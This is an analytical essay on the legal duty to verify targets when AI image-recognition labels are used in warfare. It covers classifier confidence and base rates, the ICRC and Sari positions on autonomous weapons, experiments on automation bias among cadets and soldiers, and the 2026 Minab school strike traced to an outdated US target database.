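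An early draft of the Protocol gave negotiators two options: a duty to "ensure" that targets were military, or a duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure it. Sari reports that Britain objected to the first because it implied an absolute obligation that no army could meet. The final wording, "everything feasible", requires effort, not a particular result. Attacking a lorry mistaken for a launcher is therefore not automatically a breach of the duty. An operator who skips an easy check may have breached it even if the vehicle turns out to be a launcher.

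States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. New Zealand's manual tells commanders to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their existing information is, and how much danger their forces would face in gathering more. With two minutes left, a radio call to ask about friendly launchers is probably feasible, but sending a patrol to look at the vehicle isn't.

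A short deadline reduces the number of checks that staff can make, but it provides no information about the vehicle. The 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol treated a complete lack of information about whether a military objective exists, or where it is, as a bar to attack, and nothing in it suggests that urgency lifts that bar.

The cause of the deadline also matters. In the launcher case, the operator can't control whether the vehicle drives away, but a commander who orders staff to approve hundreds of targets an hour chooses to leave them short of time. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that if this pace becomes normal, it could lower the standard by which lawyers judge what is feasible or reasonable. They cite reports that US forces aim to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

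Woodcock and Dorsey describe a risk but don't show that a court has accepted speed as an excuse. They also insist that attackers keep all their obligations at any pace, and earlier legal work supports them. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. Some of the work therefore has to happen before the two minutes begin. A headquarters that already knows where its own launchers are can answer the operator's question in seconds.

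### Four parts of verification

Sari derives four steps of verification from the treaty's wording, its drafting history and military practice, because the treaty itself doesn't list any. The steps are gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally, and "individuation", which means establishing that the target under attack is the one staff checked.

| Part of verification | Question in the launcher case | What "90 per cent" can contribute |
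|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | What do the video, the radar report and other units reveal about the vehicle and its surroundings? | One piece of information, about the type of vehicle |
| Assessing reliability | How accurate and recent is this information, and could the enemy have faked it? | Little, unless staff have test results for similar conditions |
| Legal characterisation | Is this an enemy launcher, and does any rule prohibit attacking it? | Support for the factual claim that it is a launcher |
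| Individuation | Is the vehicle in the operator's sights the one that staff checked? | Nothing that separates it from another vehicle of the same type |

Gathering information takmore than further views of the same vehicle. Denmark's manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. The attacker must also have some information about the particular target. In the Strugar case, over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence that enemy forces were at the place under attack and found none. It did not accept a bare assertion that they might have been there.

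The confidence figure is most likely to mislead in the second part. The list of feasible precautions in the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* begins with a review of the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information. Voss (2025), in *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL*, warns that people who give too much weight to vague or incorrect analysis may misjudge how confident they should be in an identification. A percentage can encourage this by making a weak analysis look precise.

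Sari argues that a machine performs part of the reliability assessment when it compares sensor data with a stored profile and requires a certain level of confidence. This seems too generous for image recognition, because in the cloud experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, confidence mostly stayed too high while accuracy fell sharply. Somebody still has to check whether the confidence score is reliable in the conditions at the time of the attack.

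Sari illustrates legal characterisation with an example very close to the launcher case. Mobile rocket launchers as a class are military objectives by nature, but this doesn't establish that an object on a sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. The confidence figure can help with that factual question, but the staff must find out who owns the vehicle from other sources and separately assess the danger to people in the warehouse.

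Individuation can fail even when the other parts are done well, for example if the sensors lose the vehicle that staff checked and pick up a similar one. Everything in the file may still be true of the first vehicle. In planned attacks, the legal review may also take place days or weeks before the attack and cover only the target described in the file. Norway's manual requires forces to identify a person again if they lose sight of them, and the same precaution makes sense for a vehicle.

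NATO calls the final recognition of a target "positive identification". Sari, citing work by the researcher Merel Ekelhof, notes that staff can sometimes satisfy the formal procedure with a single intelligence source that doesn't establish the target's legal status. An operator told that a target has positive identification should therefore not assume that someone has completed all four parts.

### Before activation or until the strike

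In the launcher case, a human chooses a specific vehicle. The operator and commander must verify it before the attack and keep their information current until then. Neither the ICRC's position nor Sari's suggests otherwise, but the two disagree about autonomous weapons. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search the edge of the town for an hour and strike any enemy launcher it finds. When the commander activates it, nobody knows which vehicle it will strike.

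The ICRC argues that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since no human intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, they must judge beforehand every strike it might make throughout the area and period in which it operates, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC accepts that this is possible only under strict limits, and wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians.

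Sari replies that nobody can finish verifying a target before there is a specific target to verify. The commander can decide in advance that enemy launchers are lawful targets, but can't decide in advance that the vehicle the weapon finds forty minutes later will be a lawful target. The duty to verify therefore continues after activation, and the weapon has to do part of the verification. Sari thinks anyone who reserves all legal assessments for humans must conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't draw.

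In the town example, where 1 vehicle in 50 was a launcher, the system gave a "90 per cent" label to 9 launchers and 49 other vehicles. Both approaches would prohibit an attack by a weapon that strikes vehicles with this label. The ICRC would regard activating the weapon as an indiscriminate attack, because the commander could expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Sari would allow the machine to verify targets only if it could do so above the threshold of doubt, and a system whose label is wrong about five times in six surely can't.

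The ICRC's and Sari's accounts also nearly agree in easy cases. Sari discusses the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for the emissions of hostile air-defence radars. It recognises a target by the feature that defines the target category. If there are no civilians nearby, an attack with it may meet the ICRC's conditions, and Sari would say that the human and the machine each do part of the verification. A camera-based weapon that has learned what launchers look like is harder to justify on either account, because it relies on visual clues that are only a proxy for the legally relevant facts.

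The two views differ in practice when circumstances change, for example if a convoy of families enters the search area after half an hour. The ICRC would ask whether the commander should have foreseen this and restricted the weapon. It also wants humans to supervise such weapons and be able to deactivate them. Sari argues that the duties to verify and to limit civilian harm must still be met when the weapon selects its target, so the weapon must return the decision to a human, make the assessment itself or disengage. He doubts that present systems can judge whether civilian harm would be excessive.

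Sari's reading of the text is better, because the duty concerns "the objectives to be attacked" and a category of target is not yet an objective in that sense. But his solution depends on the machine detecting when an identification is too uncertain, and the confidence scores of current image classifiers are a poor basis for that. The strict limits that the ICRC wants set before activation are safer as a practical rule, even if setting them doesn't amount to verifying each target.

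Sari argues that, other things being equal, humans must take part if they can feasibly verify the target with greater confidence than the machine. More controversially, he would allow a capable machine to perform all four parts of verification when waiting for a human would destroy the military advantage and that advantage outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. For the launcher, this would require evidence that the software can verify ownership and surroundings as well as vehicle type, and the 90 per cent label provides no such evidence.

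### Why the law gives no percentage

A commander's information rarely comes with a meaningful probability. It might include a blurred video, a report from a source of uncertain loyalty and a radar detection from that morning. The ICRC holds that the assessments the law requires depend on context and values, and can't be reduced to a numerical formula.

A fixed number would also have to apply to very different attacks. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the common idea of a single threshold of certainty neither reflects practice nor gives proper effect to the balance in the law. Sari agrees that the necessary certainty varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistaken identification. A commander may reasonably need less certainty about a launcher that seems about to fire on a town than about one that has been parked for a week.

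This flexible approach can be abused. The military advantage of destroying a launcher exists only if the vehicle is a launcher. A commander who accepts weak evidence because launchers are valuable targets may be counting an advantage that the evidence hasn't established. The commander should therefore discount the advantage by the chance that the label is wrong.

Because the law sets no numerical threshold, it is harder to show afterwards that an attacker accepted too little certainty. But a legal minimum of 90 per cent would probably make matters worse if staff could meet it by quoting the software's figure. In the launcher case, they would have met it as soon as the label appeared, although the real probability that the label was correct in the town might be 16 per cent. Armed forces can still set numerical thresholds for their own decisions, provided they know what the numbers measure.

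### From reasonable belief to near certainty

States and courts have described the required certainty in different words. Sari collects many of the published standards. The table adds one from US counter-terrorism policy.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt requires more information |
| British manual | The target gets the benefit of the doubt if the doubt is substantial |
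| Norwegian manual | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| French and Spanish manuals | Reasonable certainty |
| US *Law of War Manual* | An honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |
| US counter-terrorism guidance of 2013 | Near certainty that the target is present |

Courts that review an attack afterwards apply a test usually called "reasonable belief". In the Karadžić appeal, the judges asked whether an attacker in that situation, with the information available, could reasonably have believed that the object was contributing to military action. The belief can be mistaken, but it must be more than sincere, because a commander can sincerely believe something that no careful person would have concluded from the evidence.

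"Reasonable certainty" sounds stricter than reasonable belief. A person might reasonably believe a claim that they consider 60 per cent likely, but few people would call themselves certain of it. NATO also uses "reasonable certainty" in its definition of positive identification. Sari treats such operational standards as policy that helps forces comply with the law, so they don't prove that the law itself requires the same level of certainty.

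Norway's standard is the only one in the table that translates easily into a number, since "more likely than not" means above 50 per cent. If 1 vehicle in 50 in the town is a launcher, the probability of 16 per cent fails even this test. If 1 in 5 is a launcher, the probability is 69 per cent, which would pass in Norway but would be hard to describe as reasonable certainty. The wording of the standard matters in that middle range, but in the town it matters less than whether anybody corrects the 90 per cent for the base rate.

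The Red Cross commentary is at the cautious end. Critics consider its standard unrealistic because intelligence in war is almost never complete. But the commentary calls for more information and doesn't say that slight doubt always rules out an attack, so it is less extreme than it may sound. Its advice is plainly right when the attacker has an easy check available and enough time to make it, but much less helpful when a slight doubt remains after every feasible check.

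Before July 2023, the US *Law of War Manual* stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status for people or objects. The July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. In the launcher case, staff therefore need information indicating that the vehicle is a military objective, and can't treat it as one merely because nobody has shown that it's a lorry.

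The revision changed the starting point but did not specify how strong the information must be. A label with 90 per cent confidence "indicates" a launcher in the ordinary sense of the word. Whether that is enough depends on the other duties in the manual, including the review of accuracy and reliability.

The "near certainty" standard comes from policy. President Obama's 2013 guidance on strikes against terrorist suspects outside areas of active hostilities required near certainty that the target was present and that non-combatants would not be killed or injured. The guidance would not have applied to a launcher on an active battlefield, and a president could change it without changing the law, as later administrations did. Still, it shows that a state can demand much more certainty than the law requires when it believes it can wait.

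### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't set a required level of certainty. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the right level of judgement can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function. Under the policy, people can exercise judgement through broader decisions about when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it manually.

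The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. Sari still cites it as the policy in force in August 2026. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems but excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover software that only labels vehicles on a screen, even if an operator relies on the label to choose a target. The duty to verify applies whether or not the policy covers the software.

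A UN group of government experts has been trying to agree on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Its draft of June 2026 would require armed forces to follow the law of armed conflict when using such weapons. It calls for human judgement and control, which need not be constant or direct. According to Sari, several delegations objected that this idea was too vague. The draft also refers to "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean either that a human must make each legal assessment or that a human must answer for it.

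The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for states to begin negotiating a binding treaty, but wanted stronger limits. In a working paper for the August talks, it warned that weapons designed to attack people could strike wounded or surrendering soldiers (ICRC, 2026). On 25 August the UN and the Red Cross jointly appealed for new bans and restrictions, but not a ban on every autonomous weapon, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

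By that date the talks had produced a draft but no binding rules. The group's task was to propose elements, so even if its members had fully agreed, states would still have had to negotiate a treaty. The draft also excludes systems for which a human determines the specific target. If that exclusion remains, a treaty based on the draft would not govern an operator who chooses to attack the vehicle by the warehouse relying on a software label.

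## How do people respond when a machine identifies a target?

An operator who sees the label "rocket launcher" has to weigh it against what the video shows. Recent experiments with cadets and soldiers mostly found less deference to the machine than writers on military AI often assume. But in two simulations, students and members of the public changed their answers more often than not in response to random advice from a robot.

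### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, for example by attacking a lorry because the software labelled it a launcher. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, an operator may never look for a bus behind a warehouse if the software draws no box round it.

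Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative, often the person's own judgement. An operator who dismisses a correct identification of a launcher and lets the vehicle drive away may be showing this aversion.

Whether someone relies too much or too little on the machine depends on how accurate it is. Suppose half the vehicles in an area are launchers and the rest are lorries. The operator can tell them apart 80 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The software is right and the operator wrong in 18 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and the reverse is true in 8 per cent (0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the software is therefore right 18 times out of 26, or 69 per cent of the time. An operator who thinks a vehicle is a lorry has good reason to doubt that view if the software labels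 it a launcher.

If haze reduces the software's accuracy to 60 per cent, it will be right in only 27 per cent of its disagreements with the operator. An operator who still defers to it shows automation bias, even though deferring was reasonable on a clear day. An experiment therefore can't show whether people follow a machine too often if it records only how often they follow it.

### When people can see the object for themselves

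*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by checking the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with some of the features partly or fully hidden.

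In each round, participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was wrong as often as it was right. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias from responses to the algorithm's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of 516 trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent of 1,592. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, by the paper's count.

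A second analysis, a regression, puts the rate of following wrong advice at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These figures are higher than the first pair because the regression uses only trials in which the algorithm's advice was wrong. The first pair divides the same mistakes by all the trials with advice, including those in which the algorithm was right and nobody could make this mistake. About half of the advice was wrong, so the percentages roughly double. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' knowledge and opinions of AI. Its figures are the better guide to how people respond when a machine is wrong.

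The 45 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count people as rejecting correct advice if they didn't change their answer, apparently even if they already agreed with the advice. The 702 members of the public did five easier rounds each, or 3,510 in all, and the algorithm gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. That comes to about 1,560 trials, close to the 1,592 in the analysis, so the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Someone who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as averse to algorithms. The true rate of aversion could be much lower than 45 per cent, and the two groups could differ more than their nearly identical figures suggest.

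The difference in automation bias looks more reliable, but its cause is uncertain. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the public had little reason to stick with their own answers. The difference in bias remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain it, though they say they can't prove this. Timing may also have contributed, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

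In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 Australian officer cadets the role of a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. Each cadet watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a person approached the team or walked past it, carrying a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadet could click a mouse to shoot, or hold fire until the clip ended. Some clips had correct labels of the kind that image-recognition software produces, some had wrong labels and some had none.

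The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. The first 54 cadets saw clear video, according to Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues' longer report on the same experiments, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. The researchers suspected that the clear video had made the labels unnecessary, so they showed darker, blurred video to another 27.

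| Labels on the video | Correct decisions, clear video | Correct decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

On the blurred video the cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, which is probably chance.

With only 27 people in the blurred round, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The statistical model estimated that cadets would decide correctly about a person in military clothing with a rifle 87 per cent of the time with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, yet this 17-point difference was not statistically significant. A much smaller difference could matter to a force that attacks hundreds of targets.

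What the person was carrying affected decisions far more than the labels did. In the model's estimates for clear video with a wrong label, cadets made the correct decision about 94 per cent of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle. When the same person held an oddly shaped camera, they correctly chose not to shoot only 32 per cent of the time, and in blurred video only 20 per cent.

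Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that in clear video cadets were right 96 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 69 per cent of the time when they should have shot. This conflicts with their own model. The figures would fit the model if 96 per cent were instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and 69 per cent the share of decisions to shoot. On that reading, almost a third of the shots in clear video were at someone with a camera or a phone.

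The cadets also stayed confident when their decisions were wrong. An operator who ignores the label and relies on the video is therefore not necessarily safer. A lorry carrying pipes could mislead the operator for the same reason it misled the software.

### When only a memory is left

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people much less information in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had unlimited time to recall which symbol it had carried.

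After participants gave an answer, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. They did this twelve times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot had said that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
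| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random guessing would have been right half the time. Participants reversed their decisions about the missile at similar rates in the laboratory (61.9 per cent) and online (66.7 per cent). The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants reversed their identifications in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

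The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Those who switched in the laboratory had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who didn't. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its answers were random. The participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. If they had known that they were right 72 per cent of the time, they could have worked out that a robot that disagreed with them in half of all rounds was no better than chance.

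Participants were less willing to change their answer from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally", which suggests that they took the possible deaths seriously. This reluctance reduced the robot's influence but didn't eliminate it.

Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task does not resemble real target identification and that their participants had no particular expertise. But the task does resemble one situation in the launcher case. If the vehicle drives under cover before the operator has had a proper look, the operator has a memory of a brief view and a label that stays on the screen.

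### A machine's recommendation or an analyst's

The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, examined whether soldiers treat a recommendation differently when it comes from a machine. It included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan was for participants to assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts in simulated targeting decisions.

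The study's abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell from it how many strikes the soldiers would have refused because a machine had recommended them.

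Shereshevsky also reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that a single study has clear limitations. His results seriously challenge the assumption that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends. But comparing how soldiers respond to machines and to humans doesn't measure how well they catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose they approved 80 per cent of mistaken recommendations from analysts and 70 per cent of those from software. They would trust the software less but still approve most of its mistaken recommendations.

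West Point cadets changed their answers about as often on advice from an algorithm (6.5 per cent of trials) as on advice from a human analyst (6.1 per cent). For members of the public the figures were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent, and neither difference was significant. One possible explanation is that people accept a machine's advice more readily when identifying an object than when making a life-or-death decision. The cadets were only naming an aircraft, while the Israeli soldiers were deciding whether to approve a strike that could kill bystanders.

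*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found this kind of resistance. Participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, even when they agreed with its advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. These are participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and people may not notice when a machine has influenced them.

Risk had a similar effect in an experiment by Pearson et al. (2016), in which 126 people chose the safest route for a military convoy while a human and an automated tool gave conflicting recommendations. Participants trusted the human more when they perceived greater risk.

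The Israeli results suggest that soldiers might be more sceptical when the software puts a vehicle on a target list than when it only labels the vehicle. If so, the scepticism comes late, because staff may already have accepted the identification that the recommendation depends on.

### What explanations and reliability figures change

The Israeli researchers also tested whether soldiers' decisions would change if "explainable AI" features showed them some of the basis for a recommendation. A reader commenting under Schneier's post wrote that the second experiment displayed three pieces of source data. According to the abstract, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

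More approvals are an improvement only if the additional ones are correct. An explanation might show a soldier that a recommendation depends on one old report, and the soldier could then reject it. But an explanation could also make a bad identification more convincing. In the launcher case, the software might highlight a row of long tubes on the back of the vehicle. That might accurately explain why it chose the label, but the tubes could still be pipes. Kahn and colleagues, citing a review of research on automation bias, note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

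Information about reliability can also change how people respond. In the West Point experiment, participants read either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing under these conditions ("high" confidence) or that this testing was still under way ("low" confidence). They weren't shown a numerical confidence level. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials with the extensively tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with the other. Among members of the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

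Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible in general, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were right half the time, so the description contained no information about which advice to follow. The cadets responded sensibly to an uninformative claim, as an operator might when a system shows 90 per cent in a place where nobody has tested it.

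In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 participants look for targets with the help of an imperfect aid, which they described as an expert or a novice. The aid gave a confidence level of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. People were more willing to comply when the aid was described as an expert and its confidence level was high.

Other research from the same period examined combat-identification aids, which help soldiers tell friendly forces from others. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that people relied on such an aid more appropriately when the researchers told them how reliable it was. Neyedli and colleagues (2011) then compared ways of displaying that reliability and found that the format affected how well people used it.

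Even the wording of an identification may affect how people respond. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment in which a software agent identified targets as friendly or enemy, people distrusted the agent most when it only gave advice. In that condition the agent reported what it "thinks" a target is, while in another it reported that it had "marked" the target. The study suggests that the tentative wording may have led people to ask why. A box with a firm label could discourage that question.

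### Why the results conflict

The four main studies put people in quite different positions and measured different things.

| Study | When the machine's view appeared | What participants could check | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | After the participant's first answer | The aircraft's visible features | Changed answers |
| Dobos and colleagues | On the video itself | The person and what they carried | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
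| Holbrook and colleagues | After the participant's first answer | Their own memory | Changed answers |
| *Black Box Warfare* | With the intelligence for a proposed strike | The information supplied | Approval of strikes, by source |

Whether people could see the object probably explains much of the conflict. People who could inspect the aircraft or the videos mostly kept to their own judgement, while Holbrook's participants, who had nothing left to inspect, usually gave way to the machine. The Australian cadets' own reports are consistent with this. When the video was blurred, the share who felt that correct labels had helped them rose from 29.1 to 37.7 per cent, and the share who felt that wrong labels had hindered them rose from 34.2 to 45.2 per cent. But there was no clear effect on their decisions, and no experiment varied visibility alone with enough people to settle the question.

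Whether the human or the machine answers first may also matter. People who have committed to an answer might defend it, which would help explain why the West Point cadets rarely switched. But Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most of them switched when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer seems to do little to stop people from switching if they doubt that answer.

In the launcher case, the operator sees the software's box and label before forming an opinion, so there is no earlier answer to compare with the final one. The label may have influenced where the operator looked and which features seemed important. The Australian videos come closest to this arrangement, and with a larger sample they would be a better test of it than any count of how often people change their answers.

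Experience with a machine can raise or lower people's trust in it. Many of the Australian cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. They had been warned that the labels might be wrong, and half the labels in the full set of clips were. Ignoring such labels doesn't reduce accuracy on average, so the cadets' behaviour isn't good evidence of algorithm aversion. Holbrook's robot was no more accurate, but its users received no feedback that could have shown them this.

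A machine's errors may be more dangerous when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a hundred correct launcher labels has good reason to trust the software and may look less carefully at the next one. Experiments in which the machine is wrong half the time can't reproduce this habit.

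High stakes don't reliably make people sceptical of machines. The Israeli soldiers were warier of the system when more civilians were at risk, but Holbrook's participants still followed random advice after reading a warning about dead children. Concern about the consequences gives people a reason to check the machine's advice, but it helps only if they have other information to compare that advice with.

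There is less evidence on workload. In the convoy experiment by Pearson et al., trust in the automated tool fell as workload rose. An operator might still rely on a tool they trust less, because they have no time to identify several vehicles on the screen themselves.

### Long shifts, missed objects and orders to trust the machine

None of the four main studies resembled a working shift, and no participant had to judge hundreds of identifications a day for weeks. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and an Australian session lasted about 20. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that their cadets never became tired and that some felt no urgency.

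Even a low error rate leads to regular mistakes at that scale. Suppose a headquarters receives 500 identifications a day, 50 of them wrong, and its staff accept wrong ones at the same 8.3 per cent rate as the rested West Point cadets. They would accept about four wrong identifications a day. The number might be higher for tired staff and lower for experienced ones.

The participants also knew that nobody would die. The West Point cadets received a few bonus points towards their course for taking part, whatever they answered. Another reader commenting under Schneier's post suggests that the Israeli soldiers may have been more careful because researchers were watching, and contrasts their caution with reports that approvals in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds. The experiment and the reports could both be accurate, since a soldier who scrutinises a recommendation in an experiment might not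 do so under orders to keep up with a long list.

Errors of omission received even less attention. Kahn and colleagues say that their design couldn't detect them, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. In the other three studies, too, the researchers chose what people had to judge. None of them measured whether an operator concentrating on a labelled vehicle would notice an unlabelled family beside it.

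None of the four studies also displayed a confidence percentage beside an identification and varied whether that percentage was accurate. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments display confidence values and use software that is right about 80 per cent of the time. Such an experiment could show whether people discount a "90 per cent" label after the weather or region changes, or only after they have seen it turn out to be wrong.

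Finally, these experiments tested individuals, while a targeting decision passes through several people under set procedures. An analyst might accept a label with reservations that the commander never hears about. Kahn and colleagues add that an armed force could instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who attacked the wrong vehicle because of such an instruction might not have been biased towards the machine.

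## How did verification fail in actual strikes?

In a real targeting process, most people start from a colleague's conclusion. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were inside. The New Indian Express reported that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders had all taken part in reviewing the target, and that confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout.

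The fullest account of what went wrong is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials, some of whom worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon hasn't published that inquiry, so outsiders can't check the officials' statements against the documents.

### The school in the target database

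Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, believed that the building, a school, still belonged to the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, as it had years earlier. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed the building to Centcom with a code marking it as a military target, and that Centcom officers used this outdated data to work out the strike coordinates. UN investigators also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

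Evidence that the building had become a school had been accumulating for about a decade.

| When | What staff could have known | What happened to the target entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2017 | New walls and entrances separated the building from the base | It still listed a Guard facility |
| 2018 | A satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | No change |
| 2019 | A US analyst noticed changes to the site and logged them | The remarks stayed in a system with no link to the target database |
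| Before the war | The school had a website, and newer imagery existed | Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry |
| February 2026 | All of the above | The site became a recommended target for the first day |

Much of this evidence was public. Anyone could have found the school online, as the Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites a satellite image from December 2025, two months before the attack, that shows the school walled off and people standing outside.

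The analyst's 2019 remarks had already done part of the verification inside the US system, but they had no effect. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains why. The official target database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

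The Decoder's headline describes the analyst's note as "saying one was a school", but both detailed accounts mention only remarks about changes at the site. If the note contained nothing else, it would have given the next person a reason to look again, which the target file lacked, but it would not have established what the building was.

Accounts of the imagery are hard to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing The New York Times, reports that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But an image that old in February 2026 would date from about 2019, when the walls and the play markings were already there. The image may have been seven years old when someone last reviewed the target, some years before the war. It may also have been too coarse to show painted lines, or the person looking at it may have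 expected a naval base and interpreted the image that way. These explanations would call for different remedies, and no published account says which is right.

Centcom had ways to catch the error. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are expected to check old Defense Intelligence Agency data against images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. Staff can also check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target through an optional process called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone at Centcom started it. Centcom did review its targets before the war. A review of whether a Guard naval facility is a lawful and useful target would not catch the error, because it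 assumes the building is a Guard naval facility.

### A thousand targets in a day

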